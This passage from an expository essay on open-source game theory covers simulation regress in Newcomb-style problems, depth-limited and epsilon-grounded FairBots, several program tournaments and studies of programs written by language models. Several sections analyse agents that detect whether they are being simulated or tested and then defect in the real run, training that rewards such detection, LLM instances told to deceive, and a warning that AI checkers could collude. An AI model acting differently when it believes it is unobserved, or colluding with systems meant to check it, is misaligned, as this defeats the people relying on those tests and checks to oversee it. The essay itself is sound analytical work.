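Philosophers had argued over a similar pair in the 1960s. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Michael Scriven (1965) claimed that some human choices are impossible to predict even in principle. He considered a person who cares more about surprising the predictor than about which option they choose. Working out the prediction and then doing something else would always surprise the predictor, whereas choosing at random among *n* options would fail one time in *n*.

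Scriven's proof assumes that the chooser knows all the predictor's data and can calculate what follows from them before the choice is due. If the data implied that the chooser would pick a particular option, the chooser would work this out and pick another, so the data would have implied something false. Hence the data either contain an error or imply nothing about the choice. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help the predictor, because the chooser can work it out from the same data.

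A year later Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, identified a hidden premise in Scriven's proof, that the predictor and the chooser can both do enough calculation. The proof matters only if the predictor can, since otherwise a better predictor might succeed, and the chooser must be able to calculate enough to copy the prediction. But the amount each needs depends on how much the other does.

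For any given chooser, some predictor could finish simulating it, and the same is true with the roles reversed. It doesn't follow that there is a pair in which each finishes simulating the other. Lewis and Richardson call the claim that such a pair exists the *Compatibility Premise*. They see no reason to accept it, and they take the strange conclusion it leads to as a reason to reject it. In a footnote they compare it to an arms race in which the weapons each country needs depend on the weapons the other has, so there may be no pair of levels that satisfies both.

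Scriven could avoid the Compatibility Premise by giving the chooser unlimited time. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. If either finished, the other could eventually finish as well, which would make the premise true. If the premise is false, neither ever finishes, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle. They described this simulation regress decades before it appeared in the literature on program games.

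### Counting the steps

If each side learns the other's output by running it, the same step-counting argument applies as for the two FairBots. If the predictor finishes in *p* steps and the agent in *a* steps, then *p* ≥ *a* + 1 and *a* ≥ *p* + 1. These can't both be true, so the two can't both finish.

Step limits determine which side fails to finish. Suppose the predictor forecasts two-boxing if it runs out of time, and the agent takes one box if it runs out of time.

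| Agent's limit | Predictor's limit | Which simulation finishes | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 1,000 steps | the agent's run of the predictor | $1,000 |
| 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | the predictor's run of the agent | $1,000,000 |

In the first row, the predictor simulates the agent, which simulates the predictor, and after 1,000 steps the predictor still has no answer. It gives up and leaves the box empty. The agent simulates all of this with thousands of steps left over and takes both boxes. In the second row, the agent stops simulating the predictor before the simulation finishes and takes one box. The predictor needs only slightly more than 1,000 steps to simulate the agent up to that point, so it sees the choice and fills the box.

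The inequality *p* ≥ *a* + 1 applies only to a predictor that simulates the agent. Drescher's predictor instead reasons about the agent's code, so both the predictor and the agent finish. It can tell from a few lines of that code that the agent takes both boxes whatever the forecast is. Scriven's chooser does the opposite of every forecast, so even a predictor that reasons cannot forecast correctly if the chooser has time to reproduce the forecast.

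### Deciding before looking

The most common answer to Drescher's problem is that the agent should choose a policy before it uses its extra computation. If it first settles on always taking one box and keeps to that policy, it loses nothing by running the predictor afterwards.

The predictor must still be able to follow the agent's reasoning until the agent settles on its policy, so the agent has a deadline. The deadline is hard to meet in a variant called the limited predictor problem, where the predictor runs the agent for N steps and assumes two-boxing if the agent hasn't finished. Suppose the agent searches for a proof that one-boxing earns more, and N is a number with forty random binary digits. Any proof about this predictor has to include those digits. Searching every text of that length means trying about 2<sup>40</sup> candidates, which is more than N, so the agent misses the deadline.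 If N is enormous but has a short description, such as a tower of powers of ten, the proof can be short and the agent can find it in time.

A programmer could build in a habit of deciding early. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, suggested that an agent might instead learn this habit by practising. Given the source code of a game, it would spend part of its thinking time on smaller games of the same kind, treating each as a separate problem. It could notice that deciding early works better when the predictor is slow. But it might notice too late, in which case Demski accepts that two-boxing is probably the best it can do. An agent that decides very early, on the other hand, may commit to a poor policy.

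Another proposal is for the agent to keep itself from learning the forecast. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if it proves that the agent one-boxes. During its first M steps of reasoning, the agent follows the rule that it takes both boxes if it learns that the predictor has such a proof. Taking both boxes would make the proof's conclusion false, so a predictor that proves only true statements can't trigger the rule. The agent therefore can't discover a forecast of one-boxing during those steps. It is still a conjecture that this leaves the agent simple enough for a weak predictor to analyse.

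### Is a weak predictor a fair test?

Some people reject the limited predictor problem as unfair. In the original Newcomb's problem, an agent's payoff depends on what it chooses or would choose, but here it also depends on how the agent computes its choice. One could as easily build a box that pays only agents that pick the alphabetically first option, and no one would call an agent irrational for losing that game. Defenders can answer that a limit on running time is a milder condition, because reaching the same decision sooner never lowers the agent's payoff in this problem, and many real tasks have deadlines.

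Vanessa Kosoy, a developer of the infra-Bayesian theory described above, pressed the objection with a joke about a "predictor" that consists of the single line "return defect", with a code comment saying that it defects only because it knows the other player will. Such a program predicts nothing, and a good agent should defect against it. Demski agreed that some predictors are too weak for an agent to care about. Drescher's predictor still differs from the one-line program, because it pays a simple one-boxer $1,000,000 and the program never rewards anyone. It is hard to say how much analysis a program must do before it counts as predicting.

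Kosoy distinguishes two kinds of weak predictor in a repeated game. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, a learning agent will come to one-box, because it can find out that enough one-boxing leads the predictor to fill the box in later rounds. If the predictor only analyses source code and ignores what the agent has done, the agent will come to two-box, because nothing it does in one round changes the next prediction.

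Demski replied that whether the agent makes the investment depends on how much it values the future. If the predictor copies the agent's last action, one-boxing in this round costs $1,000 and gains $1,000,000 in the next. An agent that values the next round at less than a thousandth of the present one would two-box, though it would like to be known as a one-boxer. Kosoy agreed but saw no error in this, because such an agent is trading later money for money now.

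Demski then changed the example so that both sides study each other's code before the first round, and the slow predictor gets even that round right. A predictable one-boxer then earns more from the start, so impatience cannot explain why the other agent two-boxes. Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the predictor is right in the first round. It would have to learn this, for example by meeting many predictors, and it would then also learn that one-boxing goes with a full box. They disagree about whether a theory of rational choice must cover a single encounter that the agent can only reason about, or need only do well when the agent can learn from experience.

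Kosoy also described a version in which an agent can learn not to look. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state and the random numbers it will use, and simulates the agent. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that is too expensive for the predictor. If it fails, the predictor could assume two-boxing. With the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, the agent has four options:

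| What the agent does | Opaque box | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks cheaply and one-boxes | full | $1,000,000 |
| Thinks cheaply and two-boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| Runs an expensive program and one-boxes | empty | $0 |
| Runs an expensive program and two-boxes | empty | $1,000 |

These rewards stay the same from round to round, so even a simple value-based learner that tries all four options will settle on the first. Such learners do the opposite against a copy that draws its own random numbers. Here the predictor foresees even the learner's experiments, so the learner never finds a full box when it two-boxes. Training now favours both one-boxing and leaving the predictor alone.

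### Paying to simulate

Drescher's agent can simulate the predictor at no cost, and the predictor knows that the agent will do so. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which simulation has a cost and the simulated player doesn't know whether it is being simulated. The paper takes an ordinary two-player game and gives one player, the simulator, an extra action: at a cost *c*, it can learn the other player's actual action, including the outcome of any randomisation, and then play its best response.

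In their main example, Alice must decide whether to let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If she trusts Bobble and it cooperates, each gains $25,000. If she trusts Bobble but it has told its AI to steal, she loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If she walks away, neither gains anything. Without simulation, Bobble would most likely cheat, so Alice walks away.

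Now suppose Bobble shares enough code for Alice to test the AI for $7,000. If she always tested, Bobble would always cooperate, but then she would save money by not testing. In the equilibrium with testing, each side randomises just enough to leave the other indifferent:

- Testing costs $7,000 and saves Alice $100,000 whenever Bobble would have cheated. She is indifferent if Bobble cheats 7% of the time.
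- Cooperating earns Bobble $25,000. Cheating earns $150,000 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she tests. Bobble is indifferent if she trusts blindly one time in six and tests the rest of the time.

Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. There is still an equilibrium in which she walks away, so being able to test makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. When tests are cheaper, Alice still tests five times in six, but Bobble's rate of cheating falls in proportion to the price. If a test costs more than $20,000, she never uses it.

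Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It covers games where, if the simulated player could openly commit to one action, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium. In these games, with a few technical exceptions, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

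Simulation does not change the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma in this model. The simulator always makes its best response, which is to defect whatever it has seen, so the other player has no reason to cooperate and each gets a payoff of 1. FairBot avoids this outcome because its code makes it cooperate in return. The assumption that the simulator always makes its best response also explains why Drescher's agent gains nothing by running the predictor.

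The ability to simulate can even hurt the player who has it, as in this game, where the row player is the simulator and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the equilibrium is Down and Left, which gives the row player 2. If the column player expects to be simulated, it knows the row player will answer Left with Down and Right with Up. Left would then give the column player 1 and Right would give it 2, so it chooses Right, and the row player gets 1. Free simulation adds this outcome, which is worse for the row player, as a second equilibrium, even though the row player can choose not to simulate. If someone paid the row player to simulate, the better equilibrium would disappear.

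In another of the paper's examples, simulation leaves both players worse off. Two business partners can earn 100 each, and one of them protects the money with a password. If the other can simulate the choice of password with little effort, they will steal the money. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the business. Kovařík and colleagues show that deciding whether simulation helps both players is computationally hard in general, but that a fast method finds all the equilibria when simulation takes little effort and the game's payoffs have no special pattern.

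These results assume that the simulation is accurate and that the simulated AI can't tell the simulation from the real game. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party might supply false code or change the code afterwards, and that more capable systems may learn to recognise a test. They also make the strong assumption that a simulation reveals the outcome of a coin toss. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) covers the case where it doesn't.

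### Giving the predictor more computation

A designer who controls the environment can avoid Drescher's problem by giving the predictor more time than the agent. The predictor can then run the agent to the end, including any attempt the agent makes to run the predictor, but the agent has to choose without knowing the forecast. Because the predictor runs a copy of the agent, Neal's argument for one-boxing applies again.

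Each forecast requires at least one extra run of the agent, so the total computation per round roughly doubles. The predictor's limit must also rise whenever the agent's does. It has to cover any outside computers the agent can use, since an agent that can rent more processing power may overtake the predictor. If the designer can't supply that much computation, they can instead restrict how long the agent thinks, which may make it worse at its other work.

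Even with extra computation, standard training still favours two-boxing if the copy draws its own random numbers. The designer can prevent this by giving the predictor the agent's random numbers, as in Kosoy's version, but this makes the agent's every move predictable.

A predictor that plays for its own payoff can do worse because it can simulate the other player. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an example by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein (2015) in which a human and a powerful predictor each write down a number. Each receives the number of dollars they wrote if the two numbers add up to no more than ten, and otherwise both get nothing. The human, who can't simulate the predictor, writes 9, assuming the predictor will foresee it. The predictor does foresee it and writes 1, because any larger number would leave both with nothing. A predictor that follows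 a fixed rule for filling a box can't be exploited this way, because it has no payoff of its own.

The method also requires someone to decide which side gets more time. Two players who submit FairBots independently have no one to do this, and the two programs cannot each have more time than the other, so each needs a stopping rule in its own code.

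## Stopping after a fixed number of nested simulations

The simplest stopping rule is a counter. A program that simulates another gives it a number one lower than its own. When a program's number is zero, it answers without simulating anyone. That answer is the *default action*, and the starting number is the *depth limit*. The counter guarantees an answer, but the answer can depend on the depth limit and default action that the programmer picked, and an agent that can read the counter can exploit it.

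### Working up from level 0

In Newcomb's problem, a level-0 predictor returns a default forecast. A level-*k* predictor runs the agent and, if the agent calls the predictor, answers from level *k* − 1. If agent(*j*) stands for a run of the agent that can call the level-*j* predictor, the rule is:

```
predictor(k):
    if k = 0: return default forecast
    return agent(k - 1)
```

If the agent calls the predictor once per run, level 3 takes 3 runs of the agent. The planner described earlier calls the predictor twice per run, once for each choice, so level 3 takes 7 runs and level 10 takes 1,023.

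Suppose the default forecast is one-boxing, the environment fills the box according to the level-3 predictor's forecast, and the real agent can also call that predictor. The table shows three agents. The first always one-boxes, and the second does the opposite of what the predictor it calls forecasts. The third checks the level of the predictor it can call, two-boxes if that level is 3, and one-boxes if it is lower.

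| | Always one-boxes | Does the opposite | Reads the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 forecast | one-boxing | one-boxing | one-boxing |
| Level 1 forecast | one-boxing | two-boxing | one-boxing |
| Level 2 forecast | one-boxing | one-boxing | one-boxing |
| Level 3 forecast | one-boxing | two-boxing | one-boxing |
| Real run | one-boxes | one-boxes | two-boxes |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |

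The default stops mattering at level 1 for the first agent, but it always matters for the contrary agent because each level's forecast reverses the one below. Even levels forecast one-boxing and odd levels forecast two-boxing, so raising the limit doesn't make the forecast settle. At level 3 the box is empty and the agent takes only that box. At level 2 the box would be full, and the agent would take both boxes and get $1,001,000. The forecast is wrong in both cases because the real agent can run the predictor at the same level that was used to decide whether to fill the box.

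The environment can make the forecast correct by letting the real agent call only level 2, as the copy inside level 3 does. The copy and the real agent then receive the same answer and act alike, provided any random numbers they use are the same. The contrary agent is told "one-boxing", takes both boxes as level 3 predicted, and gets $1,000. The answer it received came from level 2, while level 3's forecast determined what was in the box. This fits Demski and Garrabrant's conclusion that a predictor of such an agent must either be wrong or keep its forecast hidden.

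The planner, too, now gets an answer at every level, but ending the regress doesn't correct its reasoning. Like Drescher's agent, it treats that answer as settled and takes both boxes. Level 1 and all higher levels therefore predict two-boxing, and the planner gets $1,000.

### What an agent gains by reading the depth

Let *p* be the probability that the agent one-boxes in the simulation that decides the box, and *q* the probability that it one-boxes in reality. Its average payoff is

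1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *q*).

An agent that can't tell the two runs apart has *p* = *q*, because it follows the same policy in both. Its best policy is always to one-box, which earns $1,000,000. An agent that can tell them apart by reading the depth does best with *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, which earns $1,001,000, or 0.1% more. In the prisoner's dilemma against a program that copies the agent's simulated action, the payoff is 3*p* + 1 − *q*, where *p* and *q* are now the probabilities of cooperating. Reading the depth raises the best payoff in this game from 3 to 4, an increase of a third.

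An agent that plans and knows the set-up has this incentive whichever decision theory it uses, because nobody simulates the real run, so the agent loses nothing by two-boxing there.

Training can reward detection much more strongly. Standard training credits only the real action, so it lowers *q* whether or not the network can distinguish the runs. If the network can't distinguish them, *p* falls too and the policy ends up with $1,000, as before. If it can, nothing pushes *p* down, and a policy that began by one-boxing can learn to take both boxes and still get the full one. With this kind of training, a policy that detects the depth can earn about a thousand times as much as one that doesn't. A method that compares whole policies, such as evolution strategies, favours detection by only the 0.1%, because it would find one-boxing even without detection.

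### FairBots with a counter

A FairBot with a depth limit needs one extra line:

```
FairBot(k), playing an opponent:
    if k = 0: return cooperate
    return the opponent's action against FairBot(k - 1)
```

Suppose one player submits FairBot(3) and the other FairBot(2). The first runs the second, which runs the first with its counter at 2, and so on. After five simulations, a copy of the second program reaches zero and cooperates. Every program above it copies that answer, so both players cooperate and get 3. The two programs can differ in their counters, spaces and semicolons and still cooperate. If level 0 defected instead, the same chain would pass "defect" upwards and each player would get 1. The two naive FairBots had two consistent outcomes and no way to select one, but here the default action at level 0 determines the outcome.

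FairBot(3) decides by running its opponent against FairBot(2), so an opponent that treats those two programs differently can mislead it.

| Opponent | Against FairBot(2), simulated | Against FairBot(3), real | FairBot(3) plays | Payoffs: FairBot, opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperate | 3, 3 |
| Always defects | defects | defects | defect | 1, 1 |
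| FairBot with any counter | cooperates | cooperates | cooperate | 3, 3 |
| Does the opposite of FairBot | defects | cooperates | defect | 4, 0 |
| Defects only if the counter is 3 | cooperates | defects | cooperate | 0, 4 |

The last opponent does better than any cooperator, so two FairBots with counters are not a program equilibrium. Either player would gain by switching to a program that reads the other's counter.

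The same thing happens at the end of a repeated game. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld likens answering without a simulation to the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, when neither player has seen the other move. The strategy *tit-for-tat* cooperates in that round and afterwards copies the opponent's previous move. FairBot(3) goes through four such rounds, from level 0 to level 3. If both players know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, because no later round remains in which to punish defection. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the argument runs back to the first round. With a depth limit, the argument needs only one step, because only the real run has a payoff. Defecting in that run adds 1, so two programs that both recognise it both defect.

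In 2014, a user posting as tetronian2 held a tournament in which programs could run each other but not read each other's code. Each match lasted 100 rounds. One participant described a program that cooperates until round 98 and then simulates what its opponent will do in rounds 99 and 100. If it finds a defection, it defects for the rest of the match, so an opponent that plans to defect at the end loses more than it gains. The simulations always finish because each one is of a later round and there are only 100 rounds.

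That defence depends on the opponent acting in round 100 as it did in the simulation. Another participant entered a program that tried to detect whether it might be inside a simulation. It ran its opponent against a program that simulates its opponents, and took a timeout as a sign that the opponent was a simulator too. If the run timed out, it cooperated, because it might then be inside a simulation itself. Otherwise it played tit-for-tat and defected in the last round.

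### Tournaments under a time limit

A time limit also stops the regress, but at a depth that depends on how fast the computer and the opponent's code run. Time limits also work poorly when nested. If each program allows its simulation ten milliseconds, the outermost limit expires first because it started first, before the inner programs can stop their own simulations and return a default.

Alex Mennen ran an early test on LessWrong in 2013. Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. The function received the opponent's source code and played one round against every other entry. A program that had not answered after 10 seconds got the payoff for cooperating, and its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector, so failing to answer was never better than defecting.

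Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) lists 21 entries. The top three scored 39, 38 and 36 points, and all three ignored the opponent's code and acted at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, defected about 80% of the time. A random program is hard to simulate usefully, because it may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game. Luck also affected the scores, as three identical programs that always cooperate scored 24, 28 and 26. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, Sy's program averaged 34.95 and came third, behind entries by Quinn (37.08) and selbram (36.15).

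Several simulating entries started a timer in a separate thread so that they could abandon a slow simulation and defect. Quinn's program exploited those that didn't. It cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators and waited nine seconds before defecting against everyone else. An opponent that ran it twice would pass the 10-second limit and score 0 instead of 1. This didn't raise Quinn's own score, but lowering a rival's could still help, because only first place won the prize of half a bitcoin. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses how such contests should reward results. Another simulating entry crashed whenever its opponent's code tried to run code of its own.

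A later, harsher tournament on Manifold disqualified slow programs. According to Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, entries were JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters, matches lasted from 1 to 100 games, and the time limit was one second. Of 62 submissions, 42 passed the checks for errors, timeouts and tampering. The organiser, Isaac King, disqualified one program for simulating bot 42.

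The winning program, by a participant called Multicore, simulated its opponent and was the only entry to score more than the 84 points that each would have earned if all had cooperated. It ran its opponent three times, once to predict its move in the current game and twice to predict its moves in the next two games if Multicore's program defected in both. If the opponent would cooperate now and then punish the defections, the program played tit-for-tat. Otherwise it defected, including against unconditional cooperators and programs that ignored their opponent's moves.

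The program showed the simulated opponent the source code of tit-for-tat instead of its own. An opponent that simulated in return would therefore run a program that simulates no one, and the regress would end there. The program also contained its own version of the function that King supplied for running other programs. Some entries looked for traces of King's function to tell whether they were being simulated, and Multicore's version left no such traces.

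| Manifold entry | Method | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Multicore | simulates the opponent | 85 |
| Benjamin Cosman | stored responses to known opponents | 80 |
| Daniel Filan | apparently also aimed at known opponents | 77 |
| Tit-for-tat | copies the opponent's last move | 66 |
| Always defects | – | 57 |
| Always cooperates | – | 42 |

Programs that merely recognised their opponents did well for practical reasons. Entrants had to publish all but one of their programs, so a rival could work out the best response to each in advance and look it up by number. A lookup takes almost no time, can't hang and fits into 240 characters. Some entries also cooperated with only one chosen program, to help it win. Filan realised afterwards that the profitable plan was to submit two such helpers and bet on the third program. In Multicore's analysis, helpers explained most of the gaps between the leading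 scores, though not their order.

Checking the opponent's code first can also make simulation safer. An entrant in a related contest, *The Darwin Game*, worried about slow opponents and code planted to disqualify simulators, so the entrant's program simulated only opponents whose code had at most two opening brackets. But text checks are easy to fool. The program that came last in Mennen's tournament cooperated with any opponent whose code contained "quine" or contained neither "eval" nor "thread", so it would cooperate with a program consisting only of "defect".

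### Programs written by language models

The human entrants often ran out of time or didn't know the programming language. Language models have neither problem. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 write programs for repeated contests. In each of ten stages, two instances wrote Python programs that played ten rounds against each other. Before the next stage, each instance could read its opponent's last program and the results. The researchers told some instances simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

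The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they grew simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. These react to past moves rather than code, so they never have to run the opponent, and the regress doesn't arise. The models still responded to each other by rewriting their programs between stages. Only 9.9% of the programs written after the first stage showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

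One program did simulate its opponent in the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins. For each of its possible moves, the program worked out the opponent's reply, then chose the move with the best resulting score. It assumed that the opponent would take whatever looked best in the short term, so it didn't need to run the opponent's code. This is a depth limit of one with a greedy player as the default. The program finishes quickly, but it can't detect that an opponent would reward restraint.

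The instances instructed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents more often, but did not substantially outperform them. These results come from two games in which the players had full access to each other's code. At least one of the games, the prisoner's dilemma, is well covered in the literature on which such models train.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses short English texts as strategies instead of code. A language model reads two strategies and decides whether the first player shares a sum of money with the second or keeps it all. The strategy that scored highest, Mirror, shares only with players that would share with it. When two Mirrors play, as with two naive FairBots, it is consistent for both to share or for neither to. Claude Opus 4.6 decided that they share, as did GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 when Glass repeated the judging. The judge's own tendency served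 as the default action, and nothing in the strategies guaranteed that it would be cooperative.

Other strategies in Glass's tournament did not need this. One, Chivalry, treats each player as that player would treat an unconditional cooperator, so it stops at depth one by construction. It came third of nine and took the money from strategies that punish unconditional cooperators.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) avoids the regress altogether by concentrating on programs that search for proofs. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. The researchers treat this as a warning, because two AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work could use the same knowledge to collude.

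### A ladder with no visible top

A fixed counter fails because the opponent can see which level is the last. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld describes a way round this in which the player, rather than the program, randomises. The player draws one program from a ladder and submits it:

- Rung 0 always cooperates.
- Rung 1 cooperates if the opponent cooperates with rung 0.
- Rung 2 cooperates if the opponent cooperates with rung 1, and so on upwards.

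These are the FairBots with counters from before, but the opponent no longer knows which counter the player will submit. Suppose the opponent's program faces rung 0. If this is the real game, defecting gains 1. If rung 1 is the real player and is running a test, defecting loses the 3 that rung 1 would have given. The program receives the same input in both cases.

Let *q*<sub>j</sub> be the probability that the player submits rung *j*. Defecting against rung *j* gains 1 with probability *q*<sub>j</sub> and loses 3 with probability *q*<sub>j+1</sub>. Cooperating is better if 3*q*<sub>j+1</sub> > *q*<sub>j</sub>, so each rung must be more than a third as likely as the one below. Tossing a coin until it lands heads, and going up one rung for each tails, satisfies this:

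| Rung | Probability | Average gain from defecting against it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |

Each further rung halves both the gain and the loss, so the loss is always larger. An opponent that cooperates with every rung averages 3, and no program averages more. If both players use this ladder, both always cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another program.

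The ladder must have no top rung. If the player never went beyond rung 10, defecting against rung 10 would carry no penalty. The player would then avoid that rung, making rung 9 the last, and the same reasoning would apply to each rung down the ladder. With a coin, this matters little in practice because the player reaches rung 10 or higher about once in a thousand games.

The same device works for Newcomb's problem if the environment draws the predictor's level at random and the default forecast is one-boxing. An agent that two-boxes when it sees level *j* gains $1,000 with probability *q*<sub>j</sub> and loses $1,000,000 with probability *q*<sub>j+1</sub>. One-boxing is therefore the better choice if each level is only slightly more than a thousandth as likely as the one below.

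All this depends on what the opponent believes, because an opponent that meets an unconditional cooperator can read only that program and must judge whether a higher rung could have been in its place. Oesterheld would suspect a ladder if its programmer had published on program equilibrium. In an ordinary tournament he would mostly exploit unconditional cooperators, since he guesses that perhaps 30% of entries there don't work. The ladder also does not protect against an opponent that recognises simulations by other means, such as a clock or the name of the function that runs it.

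It also doesn't change the direction of standard training, because defecting in the real game scores 1 more whichever rung the learner faces, and the resulting losses occur in other games, one rung higher. A learner trained this way ends up defecting against every rung. With the coin-toss ladder it averages 2.5, though it would have earned 3 by always cooperating.

The program, rather than the player, can also toss the coin, with a new toss at each call to decide whether to simulate or cooperate. Both players can then submit a single program with no counter to read.

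## A program that stops simulating at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a FairBot that tosses such a coin. With a small probability, epsilon (ε), it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent and copies the result:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    with probability epsilon: return cooperate
    return opponent(FairBot)
```

This program is usually called the *epsilon-grounded FairBot*. Its code has no explicit instruction to defect, so it can defect only by copying a defection.

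LessWrong users had the idea earlier. An early post described a tournament in which programs could run each other but not read each other's code, and could use a random number generator to escape endless recursion. In the discussion before Mennen's 2013 tournament, a participant called solipsist posted this same program under the name MimicBot. Jessica Taylor had also described a related program that relies on an idealised oracle.

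### Two copies always finish and cooperate

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. A(B) tosses a coin that makes it return "cooperate" at once with probability 0.05. Otherwise it starts B(A), which does the same with its own coin. The chain reaches *n* nested calls only if the first *n* tosses all come out as "simulate", which has probability (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. This shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. At ε = 0.05, about one chain in 170 reaches 100 nested calls.

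Let *m* be the average number of nested calls below a run. With probability 1 − ε the run starts one call, which has *m* more below it on average. So *m* = (1 − ε)(1 + *m*), which gives *m* = (1 − ε)/ε, or 19 calls at ε = 0.05.

The innermost run cooperates and every run above it copies the answer, so both players cooperate and get 3. The same result follows from the equation *p* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*, where *p* is the probability that a run cooperates. When ε > 0, the only solution is *p* = 1. When ε = 0, the equation becomes *p* = *p*, which any value satisfies.

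Only one of the two programs needs the coin. If B is the naive FairBot, it always runs A, but A tosses the coin again each time, so a chain that starts with A has 38 nested calls on average. Oesterheld states the general result that, in this prisoner's dilemma, the two programs cooperate in equilibrium for any two values of ε from 0 to 2/3, as long as at least one is above zero. This result relies on each run starting at most one other. If a program runs its opponent twice, the calls can multiply faster than the coin ends them.

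Each run also needs fresh random numbers. For ε = 1/32, for example, the program could read five random bits and cooperate if all are zero. If a programmer resets the random number generator to the same seed at every call, as people often do to make experiments repeatable, each nested run gets the same bits as the first. At ε = 0.05, 95% of games would never finish.

The default action determines the outcome, even if each toss rarely selects it. If both programs defected by default, the equation would be *p* = (1 − ε)*p*, so *p* would be 0 and each player would get 1. If A cooperates by default and B defects by default, both with ε = 0.05, the chains end on each default about half the time, and each player averages about 2. If A's ε is raised to 0.2, each program cooperates about 80% of the time.

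### What an opponent gains by cooperating

An opponent of this program receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game. It therefore defects with the same probability *d* in both, unless it has some other way to tell them apart. FairBot defects with probability (1 − ε)*d*. The opponent gets 3 when FairBot cooperates and 1 more when it defects itself, so it averages

3(1 − (1 − ε)*d*) + *d* = 3 + *d*(1 − 3(1 − ε)).

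The bracketed expression after *d* is negative when ε is below 2/3, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. At exactly 2/3, the opponent gets 3 whatever it does. The limit in solipsist's post is 1/2 because the other player's cooperation was worth only 2 in that tournament.

A programmer can therefore choose ε from a wide range. A smaller ε makes the program take longer to run, and a larger ε makes it lose more to opponents that always defect.

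| ε | Average nested calls between two copies | FairBot's payoff against a constant defector | The defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 3.00 |

An opponent that can recognise a simulation still gets 4 by cooperating in the simulation and defecting in the real game. Removing the counter eliminates only the easiest way to recognise one. A program might still, for example, keep calling functions until the memory for them runs out, and count the calls. A low count would suggest that other programs are already running above it.

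Even with the coin, standard training still pushes a learner towards defecting against this FairBot. Cooperating in the real game lowers the learner's payoff by 1, while cooperating in the simulation raises it by 3(1 − ε) on average, or 2.85 at ε = 0.05. Standard training counts only the first effect, so the learner ends up with an average of 1.15 a game. If the simulated learner shares the real one's random numbers, both take the same action. Cooperating then earns 3 a game and defecting earns 1.15 on average, so training favours cooperation.

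### Long chains and ways to shorten them

Nineteen nested calls take almost no time if each one runs a few lines of Python, but they take a lot of computation if each one runs a large neural network. Filan finds the process wasteful because the two programs keep simulating each other until a random draw stops them. Programs that prove things about each other need only the time the proof takes, and that time doesn't depend on ε.

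Long chains can also break cooperation. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second, copies the result, and defects if time runs out. Suppose one second is enough for ten runs of FairBot. At ε = 0.05, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten runs stops the chain, in which case BudgetBot defects against a program that would have cooperated. At ε = 0.5, the chance is about one in a thousand.

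A commenter on the post suggests giving each program a fixed allowance of computing steps, part of which it can pass to the programs it simulates. This guarantees that the simulations end. But if a program can read how much of the allowance remains, it once again has a counter, and it could defect whenever the allowance is full.

In Filan's interview, Oesterheld suggests a shortcut that leaves the program itself unchanged. A compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions, could recognise that two programs will only call each other until a coin stops them. It could then skip the calls:

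1. Draw the depth at which the chain would have ended, using the same probabilities as the coin tosses.
2. Take the default action of the program that would have stopped there.
3. Apply each program's reaction to that action, once for every level on the way up.

When two epsilon-grounded FairBots play each other, each cooperates by default and otherwise copies the move it simulates. The compiler can therefore return "cooperate" at once, without drawing the simulation depth. This is much simpler than a general search for proofs, because the compiler only has to recognise a few patterns. It doesn't help if the compiler can't analyse the opponent's code, which is likely when the opponent is a large neural network.

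The post also describes a program that edits a copy of its opponent's code, replacing every call that simulates the program with the answer "cooperate", and then checks whether the edited code can still defect. The epsilon-grounded FairBot passes this check because both of its lines now return "cooperate". But when two of these programs meet, neither contains a simulation call to replace, so neither can show that the other won't defect, and both defect.

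### Opponents that always cooperate
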